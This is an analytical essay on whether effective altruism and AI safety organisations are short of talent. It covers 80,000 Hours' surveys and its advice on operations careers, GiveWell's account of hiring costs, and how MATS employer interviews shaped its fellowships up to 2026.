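The best numbers in the 2025 debate came from Lauren of Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to work on animal welfare. Of the 3,000 jobs it published from 2021 to 2024, the organization classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers had to readvertise 18% of these, compared with 2.5% of the rest, which is evidence that some jobs are harder to fill. However, some of the difference comes from the definition of "high-impact", which was partly based on whether a job needed a scarce skill. Most of the high-impact jobs also weren't readvertised. The figures are for animal welfare, so they don't show how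 often AI safety employers fail to fill a vacancy.

Rare skills don't explain rejections as well for the jobs Ball had in mind. She thought most EA vacancies were for ordinary work such as marketing and fundraising, which many applicants could do competently. If she was right, employers were rejecting people who could have done the job, and must have done so because they gained a lot from being selective or could take on few people.

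### The cost of adding a person

GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, had already described the second of these problems in August 2013, in *We can't (simply) buy capacity*. GiveWell wrote that it had enough money for more staff and was trying to hire them, but that hiring often reduced how much work it could do in the short term. Before GiveWell could delegate a type of research, its senior staff had to do the work themselves until they understood it well enough to teach it. They then had to design assignments, find a candidate, run a trial and check the results. Some people who went through this took up more senior staff time than their work made up for.

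Hiring was also slow. It could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of a search until someone began work, and by then GiveWell's needs might have changed. The exceptions were tasks like bookkeeping and simple web development, where GiveWell came closer to being able to buy capacity because it knew what it wanted and could judge candidates by their past work.

In its October 2018 post, 80,000 Hours linked to GiveWell's account. The organizations 80,000 Hours had surveyed each had fewer than 30 staff, and together they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in the past year. It suggested thinking of each organization as having a limited number of hiring slots.

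An organization can place a high value on its last hire and still reject good applicants. Suppose an organization of 20 people gets 40 good applicants but can train only four newcomers a year. It has to reject 36 of them. It might still give up a large donation to have a better person in one of the four slots, and an even larger one to keep an employee it has already trained.

Employers had other reasons to be cautious about hiring. A disgruntled employee could temporarily undo the work of several good ones. Many organizations wouldn't let new staff do high-stakes work without lengthy training. Recruiting also took time that senior staff could spend making grants or meeting government officials, so they might decide that even a valuable hire wasn't worth the time.

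Some organizations also chose to grow slowly, including 80,000 Hours, which had popularized "talent gaps". Y Combinator, a training program for startups, had advised it to do so. When a reader asked in 2019 why it didn't employ more career coaches, Howie, a staff member, replied in the comments on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that it hoped to add some that year but still thought it right to hire slowly. Recruiting and training took time from its other work, and most people who would make good coaches had several other excellent options.

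Limited management capacity is the best-supported explanation, because employers have described it over many years and not only in reply to complaints. In 2019 the person who had run Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts wrote that "the base of talent out there is strong" but that the organization's ability to use it was weak. In late 2025, MATS also heard about a lack of supervisors. But all of this evidence comes from managers explaining their own decisions, so it doesn't show whether they could have made more room for new staff.

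Alex Parry, who had talked to many mid-career job seekers, argued in a comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026) that employers give too much weight to experience inside EA. In Parry's view, someone with two years at an EA organization can beat an applicant who has held far more responsibility elsewhere. One reason to prefer EA experience is that a person who already understands an organization's unusual goals may need less supervision. But if Parry is right, employers are rejecting the experienced managers they say they need, and the shortage is partly their own doing.

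### Could employers tell who was good?

GiveWell found that résumés and one- or two-hour interviews predicted performance very poorly. Some of its outstanding employees had looked borderline on paper, and some apparent stars had turned out badly. It came to rely more on referrals and trial periods, which take longer, and small organizations may not have the time. *Exploring a downstream recruiting support service for EA-aligned orgs* (10jwahl, 2026) reports that many lacked the staff to screen candidates systematically or even to reply to them promptly.

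In March 2019, soon after the applicant's story appeared, *EA is vetting-constrained* gave this problem a name, though the post was mainly about grantmakers. Its author, who was involved in projects that might need their money, estimated that 10 to 20 young organizations could put unemployed applicants to work if someone had time to evaluate and fund them. One startup had approached four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and admitted that it couldn't review the application properly.

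The grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for movement-building projects, had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent longer on each. The fund had supported about a quarter of them, and half had clearly fallen short. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought that many of the remaining projects needed advice, a better plan or a team as well as a decision. According to another reply, the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with good judgment and knowledge of the subject. So quicker vetting would have helped some founders, but new organizations would also have needed experienced people to guide them. *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* described a similar limit in 2021, with organizations and funders willing to pay for more research if they could find people they trusted to do it well without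 much training or vetting.

Employers believe that careful selection is worth the effort. A reply to Ball cited estimates from the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum survey of how much more the first-choice candidate was worth than the second. The median estimate was $50,000 for a junior job and $225,000 for a senior one. If those estimates are right, an employer benefits from having hundreds of applicants even for a single job.

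Another participant, Jason, doubted employers' estimates of how much more valuable their first choice was than their second. The gap was about a third of the position's value. Taken literally, this meant an employer would be roughly indifferent between the first choice working two-thirds of the time for full pay and the second choice working full time. Jason also questioned whether employers could identify the best candidate. Even on the SAT, the American college admission test, the standard error of the difference between two scores was about 40 to 45 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and few work tests are as reliable. An employer who ran the same search five times with different questions might choose three or four different people.

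Jason's argument is persuasive for the top few candidates, among whom luck probably decides many outcomes. But it doesn't justify hiring someone the employer already knows, as Ball proposed. Lauren replied that hiring the wrong person can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. If so, skipping the round saves money only if it leads to fewer than one extra bad hire per three to five hires. Neither had data on how often that happens. Luck in selection can explain why a particular good applicant was rejected, but not why the employer had only one job to fill.

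### Would higher salaries help?

*An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* raises an objection to the reported shortages. If organizations were desperate for a certain kind of researcher, did they raise the salary a lot? If they couldn't afford to, weren't they short of money rather than talent?

Part of 80,000 Hours' answer was that raising pay to attract one person can mean raising it for everyone. For example, an organization with ten employees earning $100,000 each might offer an eleventh person $110,000 and, to be fair, give everyone else the same 10% raise. The new hire would then cost $210,000, which is the newcomer's salary plus $100,000 in raises, or a little over twice the old salary. With 30 existing staff, the hire would cost $410,000.

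This cost is real but small compared with the values employers reported. The 2018 median of $3 million for losing a senior hire for three years comes to $1 million a year. An organization that believed this figure should have been willing to pay an extra $210,000 a year to get another such person. Either the raise wouldn't have attracted anyone suitable or the $3 million was too high. 80,000 Hours had reason to believe both, since it doubted the donation figures and thought many potential employees cared little about salary. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the raise, whereas 80,000 Hours advised organizations to seriously consider paying more for a specific role they couldn't fill.

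Low pay doesn't explain the rejections well, since applicants were presumably willing to work for the salary offered. Higher salaries might attract experienced managers who had never considered applying, but would probably also attract more of the kind of candidates employers were already rejecting.

### Were more applicants the right thing to ask for?

Critics pointed out in 2018 that "talent-constrained" was misleading if organizations couldn't use the talent available. An organization short of funding can normally use more money, so readers assumed that one short of talent could use more people. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' post preferred the term "organizational capacity bottleneck".

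The question came up again in February 2026, when Nick asked why well-funded organizations working on supposedly urgent problems created so few jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants with great credentials often lacked the particular skills or the knowledge of EA or AI safety that a job required. He added that a problem could need more people even if existing organizations didn't have enough managers to absorb them.

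Nick accepted that growth was hard but thought Barnes had changed the explanation of the problem. If management was the limit, he argued, funders should pay for middle managers and training. He compared the situation to the pandemic, when technology companies expanded quickly and hired people who weren't yet a perfect fit. The comparison is imperfect, because a company with thousands of employees can survive a bad hire much more easily than a nonprofit with 15. But his point about management is sound, because an organization that can train only four people a year may choose better people from a larger pool of applicants but still can't take on more than four.

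Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, imagined a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement was accurate about the tacos, but people who drove across town and got none will be annoyed and may not come back. The remedy is to say in the advertisement that only the first 50 customers will get tacos. Employers have little reason to publicize a similar limit on their own. *The career and the community* (2019), by an AI safety researcher, argued that each organization benefits from encouraging as many people as possible to apply. Together these invitations create the impression that EA jobs are the obvious choice, which makes the jobs more competitive and prestigious.

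80,000 Hours staff have mostly replied that readers are looking in too few places. In the 2018 post, 80,000 Hours suggested government agencies and established foundations, which can train many people at once. In 2025 Bella pointed out to Ball that the job board had 715 vacancies and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves part of EA, so hundreds of them couldn't be applying for every job. Conor, also of 80,000 Hours, added that the problems the movement worked on still needed more people, even if the movement itself had enough. In the slides for *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, an 80,000 Hours adviser reminded job seekers that jobs not listed on the board can also do a lot of good.

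This is good advice for someone like the 2019 applicant, who had a background in medicine and an interest in biosecurity but kept applying to EA organizations. It's a weaker reply to Ball, who was counting all applicants, not just those from EA. She asked whether any paid job on the board got few or no applications, and Bella didn't have the data. A government agency may well have more suitable jobs, but the surveys aren't evidence of it, because most of them asked EA or AI safety organizations what they needed.

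### Deciding whether to retrain

Employers who say "we need more X" think people with skill X would be useful, but the statement doesn't show how many jobs they will advertise, how experienced an applicant must be, or whether anyone has time to supervise a beginner. Employers usually have the next year or so in mind, according to 80,000 Hours, while someone building a skill needs to know about the next 5 to 20 years.

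People who already have the skill can usually find out whether an employer wants them without spending much time. Vasco, another participant in the 2025 debate, gave the example of a job offer worth $20,000 to an applicant who has a 1% chance of getting it after completing the first stage. Applying is then worth $200, so a one-hour first stage is clearly worth doing for someone who values their time at $20 an hour. The later stages may take 40 hours, but only people whose chances have improved will reach them.

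By the same calculation, a $200 benefit would justify only ten hours of study, so retraining needs much better evidence. A longer course makes sense if it greatly improves the person's chances of being hired, opens up many jobs, or teaches something valuable elsewhere. To judge this, a reader needs to know how many people employers expect to hire at the reader's level and how many applied last time. In 2018, both 80,000 Hours and its critics suggested that employers publish the ratio of applicants to hires, but in 2025 Ball was still asking individual employers for such figures, often without getting a reply.

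Where the person can learn the skill also matters. *The career and the community* recommended that most people in EA spend their first few working years building experience, connections and credentials elsewhere. When AI safety organizations report that they need managers, an experienced manager has a good reason to apply now. A new graduate would usually do better to learn management at an employer with the staff to teach it, in a job worth keeping if the AI safety vacancy never appears.

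## What happened after 80,000 Hours called for more operations staff?

80,000 Hours has credited its own advice with easing a shortage of operations staff, and about two years later it decided the shortage had returned. It published its reasoning at most stages, so operations is the best-documented case of a survey answer leading to advice and then to applicants.

80,000 Hours later described operations as "near the middle of the pack" in the August 2017 survey. It ranked slightly higher than that suggests, as its 23 votes across both columns tied for fifth among the 19 options. But generalist researchers and managers each had 33 votes, so the results alone gave little reason to single out operations.

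### The March 2018 article

In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*. Its updated version, *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, credits the 2017 survey and 12 people who had worked in operations roles as its main sources, so the survey's influence on the article is *stated*.

80,000 Hours had to interpret the survey results somewhat to support that title. It ranked the options by votes for respondents' own organizations, then left out broad skill sets, such as policy expertise, and answers that weren't types of job, such as good calibration. This left four roles: generalist research, management, operations, and administration. Experts in mathematics and statistics aren't on the list, although they received 10 votes for respondents' own organizations, as many as operations.

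The survey also didn't measure how much an operations hire was worth, because its donation question combined all roles, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers. Kyle Scott, who hired operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) placed an excellent hire toward the high end of the survey's figures, and said a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants. Both men managed operations staff, so they knew the work well but were also likely to think highly of it. Their figures have the same weaknesses as the survey's donation estimates.

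The interviews gave better reasons to expect a shortage. A team of 30 needs formal systems for budgets, contracts and hiring that a team of five can manage without, and many organizations were making that transition because their funding had recently grown. EA also attracted researchers, philosophers and software engineers more readily than people who were good at operations. Operations work brought little recognition, since colleagues tend to notice it only when something goes wrong.

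80,000 Hours thought that almost all operations staff should share EA's values and know its ideas, which made suitable people harder to find. Its reason was that operations staff make many small decisions that depend on an organization's priorities. In its experience, hiring people from the private sector who weren't especially interested in EA usually didn't work out, though it made exceptions for work such as accounting and legal advice. Some interviewees thought this mattered less than 80,000 Hours did. If they were right, employers could have eased the shortage by looking outside the movement.

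80,000 Hours wrote that promising candidates often ruled themselves out, and that a smart, hardworking person with the right mindset could usually learn the specifics fairly quickly. It suggested volunteering at an EA Global conference or working at a startup with 10 to 100 employees. Its examples included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had started as an academic project manager at FHI and become executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

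### The survey three months later

80,000 Hours ran its next survey in June 2018, mostly at the EA Leaders Forum in Oakland. Operations now received the most votes, 20 for respondents' own organizations and 21 for EA as a whole. 80,000 Hours published the results that October and called the high demand "consistent with our article".

This was weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the survey and the article weren't independent. Respondents could have read the article before they answered, and 13 of the 37 worked at 80,000 Hours or at one of five organizations whose current or former staff had contributed to it: CEA, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Open Philanthropy, FHI and the Cambridge center. The article may have persuaded some of them that operations was the problem. Others may have thought so for years, and 80,000 Hours may have learned it from their colleagues.

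Persuasion probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Votes about respondents' own organizations doubled, from 10 to 20, and an article is less likely to sway a director's view of their own team's needs than their view of other organizations' needs. But these votes were forecasts, not counts of vacancies.

The list of options had also changed, which could have affected the votes. Removing the vague "good calibration" option probably didn't free up many votes for operations, though. It had received 20 votes for respondents' own organizations in 2017, and the three options that most closely replaced it received 22 in the same category.

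Votes for "administrators / assistants / office managers" fell from 10 to 8 for respondents' own organizations and stayed at 6 for EA as a whole. If employers had wanted more support staff of every kind, these votes should have risen too. The result is consistent with a growing need for people who can design systems and lead teams. A simpler possible explanation is that an article had just made "operations" the popular word for this work.

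### Applicants arrive

80,000 Hours followed the article with two podcast interviews. The first, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), came out on June 22, 2018. It featured Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief operations officer and then chief executive of CEA before leaving to earn to give as an entrepreneur. The episode opened with an advertisement for four jobs at CEA, including two operations specialist roles, with applications closing in two weeks.

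The second interview, on July 11, was with Tanya Singh, executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at FHI. According to 80,000 Hours, Singh saved other staff more than an hour for each hour she worked. Mac Aulay had argued that a good operations person can also make new kinds of project possible, and had objected to seeing operations mainly as a way to free up other people's time. 80,000 Hours used both interviews to promote careers in operations, though the two guests had done very different jobs.

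Other people were recruiting too. Speakers at EA Global made the case for operations work, including in AI safety, and Amy Willey Labenz, who had worked in operations at MIRI and CEA, was organizing an event to bring in more operations people. In August, 80,000 Hours listed operations management as a priority path.

80,000 Hours lightly edited the article in 2020. In a note at the top, it explained that more people in the EA community had become interested in operations, "due to this post and other efforts", and that employers seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the community. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, and there were fewer openings and more competition for them. 80,000 Hours still considered operations a promising path and expected the need to persist, but thought it was less pressing than in 2018.

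The note is unusually direct evidence that career advice changed a labor market, but it comes from the organization that gave the advice and includes no figures for applicants or vacancies. One staff member who quoted it on the EA Forum was more cautious, writing that operations staff seemed a bit easier to find than before but were still hard to find.

The claim is plausible because the surveyed organizations hired only 30 to 50 people a year across all roles, so a few dozen good applicants could have filled most of the operations vacancies.

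In early 2021, *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, a post by someone who had worked full-time in operations for a year, gave similar reasons why people were discussing operations less. EA organizations had hired successfully from outside the movement, and there were only a few jobs a year for a community of more than 10,000 people. The post still recommended applying, but "strongly" advised applicants to have backup options.

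Employers filled many of these jobs from outside EA because the work required experience that was rare within it, such as several years of finance work at small nonprofits. The success of these outside hires suggests that shared values were less essential than 80,000 Hours had thought in its 2018 article, at least at larger and more established organizations, where, according to the post, an additional employee affects the culture less. The outside hires also mean that the advice to EA members was not the only reason the shortage eased.

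By the start of 2022, 80,000 Hours no longer listed operations as a priority path. A staff member explained that the list already included "work at EA organizations", which covered operations. The staff member thought research jobs at EA organizations were also a big bottleneck, but 80,000 Hours didn't want to list those separately either. Because this reason has nothing to do with demand, the removal is only partly evidence that the shortage had eased.

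### Employers disagree in January 2022

Around January 2022, someone who worked in policy asked anonymously on the EA Forum whether the 2020 note was wrong. They had spoken to senior people at three or more organizations and had the impression that the shortage was worse than ever.

A person involved in hiring at Open Philanthropy agreed that the need was urgent. Over the previous year, people had asked them to recommend candidates for operations jobs more often than for any other kind. They could easily think of more than ten organizations or projects that were struggling to hire, and Open Philanthropy itself was recruiting for almost every operations function. They attributed the change to established organizations trying to grow while many new projects were starting.

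Someone who had worked in operations for two years at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made rough guesses of the need for each type of job, from 0 (too many people) to 10 (a dire need). Junior project managers got 5, because plenty of capable students wanted to help. Experienced project managers and chief operating officers got 7, people who could manage others well got 8, and personal assistants and chiefs of staff got 9. The respondent first defined a 10 as a need so severe that an employer would pay a $50,000 hiring bonus, but lowered the bonus to $20,000 when someone asked about it.

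One recruiter had never seen a shortage, despite hiring operations staff for EA-aligned organizations both while operations was a priority path and afterward. 80,000 Hours' decision to promote operations had surprised them and several others in the field. Around 2018, one vacancy attracted at least 50 applications worth considering. By 2022, the recruiter regularly received more than 100 and had perhaps ten highly skilled candidates per round, up from two or three. The comparison is imperfect because the figures came from two different organizations.

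The recruiter thought remote work explained the difference. The recruiter's employers had always been fully remote, so they could hire anywhere and offer salaries that were competitive outside expensive cities. An organization in San Francisco or London had to persuade people to move or stay there for a job with relatively low pay and status. A graduate in San Francisco who could get a technical job would have a strong reason to take that instead.

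Most of the struggling employers named in the discussion seemed to be hiring in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, which supports the recruiter's explanation. But remote work may not have been the recruiter's only advantage. Another participant suggested that hiring might be easier in animal advocacy, which can draw on a broader existing movement. The recruiter agreed that this made sense, and added that their organization could also recruit people interested in many different topics. They later said that, given the other answers, unmet demand was probably higher than they had suggested. Their experience is good evidence that some employers had no shortage, but it doesn't show that this was true of all employers.

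The anonymous questioner replied that "operations" covered a range of skills, some much rarer than others. Their examples of what the field lacked were the chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and the chief operating officer of Redwood Research, who was also a cofounder. The recruiter agreed that such people were scarce, but found it odd to call this an operations shortage, since most operations jobs are nothing like founding or running an organization. The questioner also thought excellent junior staff were hard to find, but the recruiter disagreed, especially for employers willing to do some training.

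80,000 Hours replied that the shortage might have worsened recently after easing by early 2020. It said it would consider updating the note and would ideally check by surveying leaders again, which had "some chance" of happening in the next year. The questioner wondered whether early 2020 had been the exception, since earlier surveys had also shown a shortage.

One participant, a mid-career operations professional who wanted to move into EA, had been "somewhat disappointed" to read the 2020 note. If the Open Philanthropy recruiter was right, then for perhaps a year the note had been discouraging the people employers wanted most.

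### Back on the list without a new survey

80,000 Hours restored operations management to its top ten in March 2022. It explained in its announcement, *Which career paths are highest-impact*, that operations had become less of a bottleneck a few years earlier, but that "with the new focus on rapidly scaling new organisations, it's back". Growth in funding also led it to add founding new projects to the list and move earning to give in other high-paying jobs down to "sometimes recommended". In job advertisements from early 2022, 80,000 Hours said that funders connected to EA had over $40 billion to allocate.

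The announcement cited no new survey. The call for operations staff was a *matching* decision at best, since it agreed with what several employers had reported on the forum, but 80,000 Hours justified it by the growth in funding. This was reasonable, because organizations with more money were likely to hire, and a survey could have taken months. But the growth in funding was evidence of more hiring in general, and couldn't show whether employers lacked bookkeepers, event organizers or chief operating officers.

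80,000 Hours also replaced the 2020 note. The current page has a warning that some of its information may be out of date, followed by a statement that the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 means organizations need more operations people. The table of votes below the statement is still from 2017, when operations tied for fifth.

### What 80,000 Hours advises in 2026

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* again described operations and management as neglected. It urged readers to consider these jobs even if they weren't a perfect fit.

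80,000 Hours followed in April with a career review, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, in which Aaron Gertler covered operations as one part of the wider work of recruiting and training people for the field. He gave the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which received thousands of applications for a round of its policy fellowship, but had only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. Gertler wrote that readers didn't need specific experience or credentials for field-building, and that the best first step was to look at current vacancies and apply for any that fit.

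*Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a newer 80,000 Hours review for experienced managers, has more demanding advice. 80,000 Hours says employers in two recent talent surveys, one of them its own, had the most trouble hiring chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior program or people managers. A top candidate might have led operations while an organization grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. Candidates also need to know enough about AI safety to make decisions on a leader's behalf. According to 80,000 Hours, experienced professionals often apply for jobs that suit their background and get rejected early because they haven't shown this knowledge.

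The review separates these jobs from "hard ops", the field's term for work such as payroll and taxes, which chief operating officers almost always delegate to other staff or outside consultants. Employers usually expect less knowledge of AI safety for well-defined work such as building HR or IT systems. This revises the 2018 advice that almost all operations staff should fit well with the movement.

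80,000 Hours refers junior readers to the old operations review. It tells them to be optimistic, because many organizations promote their own early-career staff into senior positions when they can't find experienced outsiders who understand the field. One expert would accept someone with several fewer years of management experience if that person could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy.

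### One shortage or two?

There is fairly good evidence that people responded when 80,000 Hours announced a shortage of operations staff, and that the jobs filled. The shortage returned after 80,000 Hours withdrew its recommendation, but there is little evidence that this was because fewer people applied. The one recruiter who gave figures had more applicants in 2022 than in 2018, and more strong ones. Rising demand is a better explanation, since the Open Philanthropy recruiter had seen many organizations expanding at once.

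Growth in funding explains the timing well. 80,000 Hours cited it as a reason for the shortage in 2018 and 2022. In 2026 it expects philanthropists to try to spend tens of billions of dollars on making AI go well, and it knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. But funding doesn't explain why one employer could choose among ten highly skilled candidates while others couldn't find anyone.

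The most likely explanation is that "operations" covered at least two labor markets, and that new funding repeatedly increased demand for senior staff. An article that told capable beginners they could learn the work would mostly have produced junior applicants, who could fill junior jobs within a year or two but couldn't immediately run a growing organization. This explanation fits both the successful hiring rounds before 2020 and the shortage of managers and chiefs of staff in 2022. Location probably mattered too, since employers in expensive cities were competing for fewer people.

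The two markets are connected. The respondent from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought a junior employee could become a good project manager after about two years, so some of the people who entered operations in 2018 may have been filling more senior jobs by 2022. Nobody seems to have tracked them, and nobody published the number of vacancies and applicants at each level of seniority. The case for two markets therefore depends mainly on what a few employers remembered about their own hiring.

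The early surveys couldn't have settled the question, because an employer who needed a chief of staff in 2018 could reasonably have chosen "operations", "management" or "administrators / assistants / office managers", or all three. To help readers decide whether to apply, a survey would have to cover each job separately, including its seniority, whether it was remote, and how much knowledge of the field an applicant needed on the first day.

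## How did interviews with employers change research fellowships?

MATS interviewed employers instead of giving them a list of options, so it could find out what they meant by words like "operations". It also trains people for the same employers, so it could act on the answers itself. In early 2024 its staff held 31 anonymous interviews, initially to check the common claim that AI safety's main shortage was research leadership. Yams and colleagues found that this was only partly true, because it applied mostly to medium-sized organizations, and even they often needed people skills more than new insights about research.

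### What employers wanted in 2024

On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd explained that MATS looked for every AI safety organization that was hiring and tried to interview its most senior person working on safety. MATS then sorted the people employers described into three types. Connectors open up new research directions, usually by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and well, mostly within an existing research agenda. Amplifiers understand the research but mainly manage people and projects.

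The order of priority depended on the kind of work and the size of the organization:

| Where the work is done | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

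The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators who could also work in a huge codebase. Most small organizations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas, so they wanted people to test those ideas and had little use for a second Connector. Their founders could usually handle management themselves until the organization reached around 20 staff, when it looked for Amplifiers. Several of these organizations cared more about a candidate's ability to compromise than about research vision, which their leaders already had.

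These rankings don't show how many people of each type a fellowship should admit, because an employer whose most urgent need is a manager may still hire far more Iterators. In the comments on the report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that managers were its most important vacancy. A co-author replied that this was compatible with the findings, because one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

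Another commenter raised a more serious problem, that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organizations would need. The low demand for Connectors is therefore good evidence about the 2024 job market but weak evidence about whether the field had enough new ideas.

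### What MATS did with the answers

Yams and colleagues drew three conclusions for their own program, MATS. It should favor Iterators, because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place. It should avoid decisions that might select strongly against Amplifiers. It should also give Connectors regular contact with experienced researchers without judging them too much on short-term output, so that MATS would be more like a residency than a bootcamp for them. They state that the interviews influenced these intentions.

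It's harder to tell what the interviews changed in practice, because MATS already had other changes planned. About two weeks before the interview report came out, MATS published a review of its winter 2023–24 program, announcing wider programming tests for applicants, an advisory board for choosing mentors, a smaller share of interpretability research, more governance mentors, and three or four more research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and stay productive. MATS had been interviewing employers for months by then, so their answers could have contributed, but the review gives other reasons. For example, a mentor had suggested the programming tests, and MATS had announced the switch to research management after its summer 2023 program. MATS had also already decided to offer fewer optional seminars, because fellows gave them lower ratings and attended less when there were more.

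MATS did shift toward Iterators. In winter 2023–24 it could afford to test the programming skills of only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. In September 2026, MATS gave standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation to applicants who had passed the first stage for its Empirical track. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. (Research taste is the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and when to drop one.)

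In the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that MATS was placing people mostly as Iterators, and that the proportion of fellows who seemed to be strong Connectors had fallen. He attributed the fall to a shift toward mentors who did empirical research. He didn't mention the interviews, so this change is *matching*.

A critic in the same discussion thought the median fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half the fellows couldn't really explain by the end of the fellowship why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed both claims. He cited rising coding scores, mentor ratings and placements, and an acceptance rate that fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But a lower acceptance rate shows only that more people applied for each place. The critic suspected that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted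 machine learning skill and little else. Kidd thought this was basically correct and a good thing.

The two mostly agreed about what had changed but disagreed about what kind of researcher AI safety needs. Someone who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that the quality of participants had fallen slightly. In their view, the 2023 cohort had more impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. That would fit with the program getting better at finding dependable Iterators and admitting fewer unusual candidates.

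Incentives worked against the plan to give Connectors room to develop. One mentor pointed out that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily judge, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For their latest cohort, this mentor had chosen people who seemed happy to "just sit around and think" for the whole program. An applicant with no coding skills had struggled greatly to find mentors who wanted fellows to work this way.

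MATS opened applications for a residency in August 2026. It will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months, and one of its three tracks is for people founding a new research agenda or organization. This is close to what yams and colleagues had said Connectors needed, but MATS gave a different reason for the length, saying that some safety problems require years of sustained work. The residency also accepts only experienced researchers, whereas the worry in 2024 had been about inexperienced Connectors, who were applying to fellowships in large numbers and whom few employers wanted.

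MATS did least for Amplifiers at first, though it had promised only not to exclude them. In February 2026, Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that relatively few alumni had taken Amplifier jobs and that the field still had no good way to train people for them. He thought such training might have to look radically different from a research fellowship, because Amplifiers help other people succeed rather than produce papers.

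MATS then created a track for founders, field-builders and generalists, starting in autumn 2026. The *Founding and Field-Building* page says that organizations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling", which is very close to what growing teams had said two years earlier. The page doesn't mention the interviews, so this is another *matching* change. Most of the track is about launching something new, which is a different job from managing researchers at an organization of 20 people. A few of the listed projects come closer, including one that involves operational work to scale an alignment research team.

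### Growth and the shortage of mentors

MATS's first full-scale program had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to its *Summer 2022* page. MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023 and 63 the following winter. By the time Kidd was raising money for 2026, MATS was supporting about 100 fellows twice a year. The *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most so far, and MATS added a third cohort that autumn.

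Mentor demand and funding could explain this growth without the interviews, which are linked to it only by timing. In winter 2023–24, mentors already wanted more fellows than MATS could pay for. MATS had just cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, partly because alumni said they would have come for less, and this allowed it to fund about 18 more people. By late 2025, Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving and was asking donors for $40,800 for each additional fellow.

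The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows for each mentor in 2022 and 1.2 in summer 2026. Kidd said that 275 people had applied to be mentors for the summer program, and that 30 advisers reviewed their applications.

But most mentors supervise fellows alongside their own research. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects. Fellowships therefore take up the time of the senior people employers need as supervisors. They may also add to the supply of supervisors, because mentors get practice. Mentors that winter estimated that the program had improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average, and one thought it had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. These are self-assessments, and MATS doesn't report how many mentors went on to supervise more people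 at work.

MATS's other remedy is to employ research managers. It advertised the job with a post in which Daniel Filan, one of its senior research managers, estimated the role's value. Fellows said on average that research management helped them get 18% more done, so a manager with six fellows would add 108% of one fellow's output, or about as much as one extra fellow. Filan thought it plausible but not obvious that the figures could be taken at face value. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 had estimated only 10%, which would make a manager worth 0.6 of a fellow. Even so, Filan had decided against a research career after his doctorate, so his work supported fellows without taking a researcher away from research.

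### What employers said in late 2025

At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS concluded that a shortage of senior researchers to supervise others explained much of how AI safety organizations hire. These organizations look for people who need almost no supervision. Because a bad hire would waste a supervisor's time, they rely most on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. They give less weight to publications and interviews.

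Kidd described the same problem from the employers' side in January 2026. Many employers had money and clearly needed staff, but some managers already managed 10 to 20 people, and he believed one at Anthropic had 18. A new hire therefore had to be good enough to justify the extra management work, and preferably able to take on some of that work soon.

There were two obstacles besides supervision, and a fellowship can do little about either. Some large organizations had room for more people but couldn't get new positions approved internally. At the leading AI companies, jobs building safety measures into products usually go to engineers who already work there, because the work requires senior software skills and can't be studied from outside.

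Employers also expected that within two to five years, AI would reduce their need for juniors to carry out technical work. Experienced engineers could recognize and correct bad AI-generated code, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced tangled code that someone had to rewrite. Most of the technical organizations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, but they still wanted Iterators in the meantime. A fellowship that admitted only the people employers currently wanted therefore risked preparing them for jobs that might soon be scarce.

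### Have fellowships adopted the employers' proposals?

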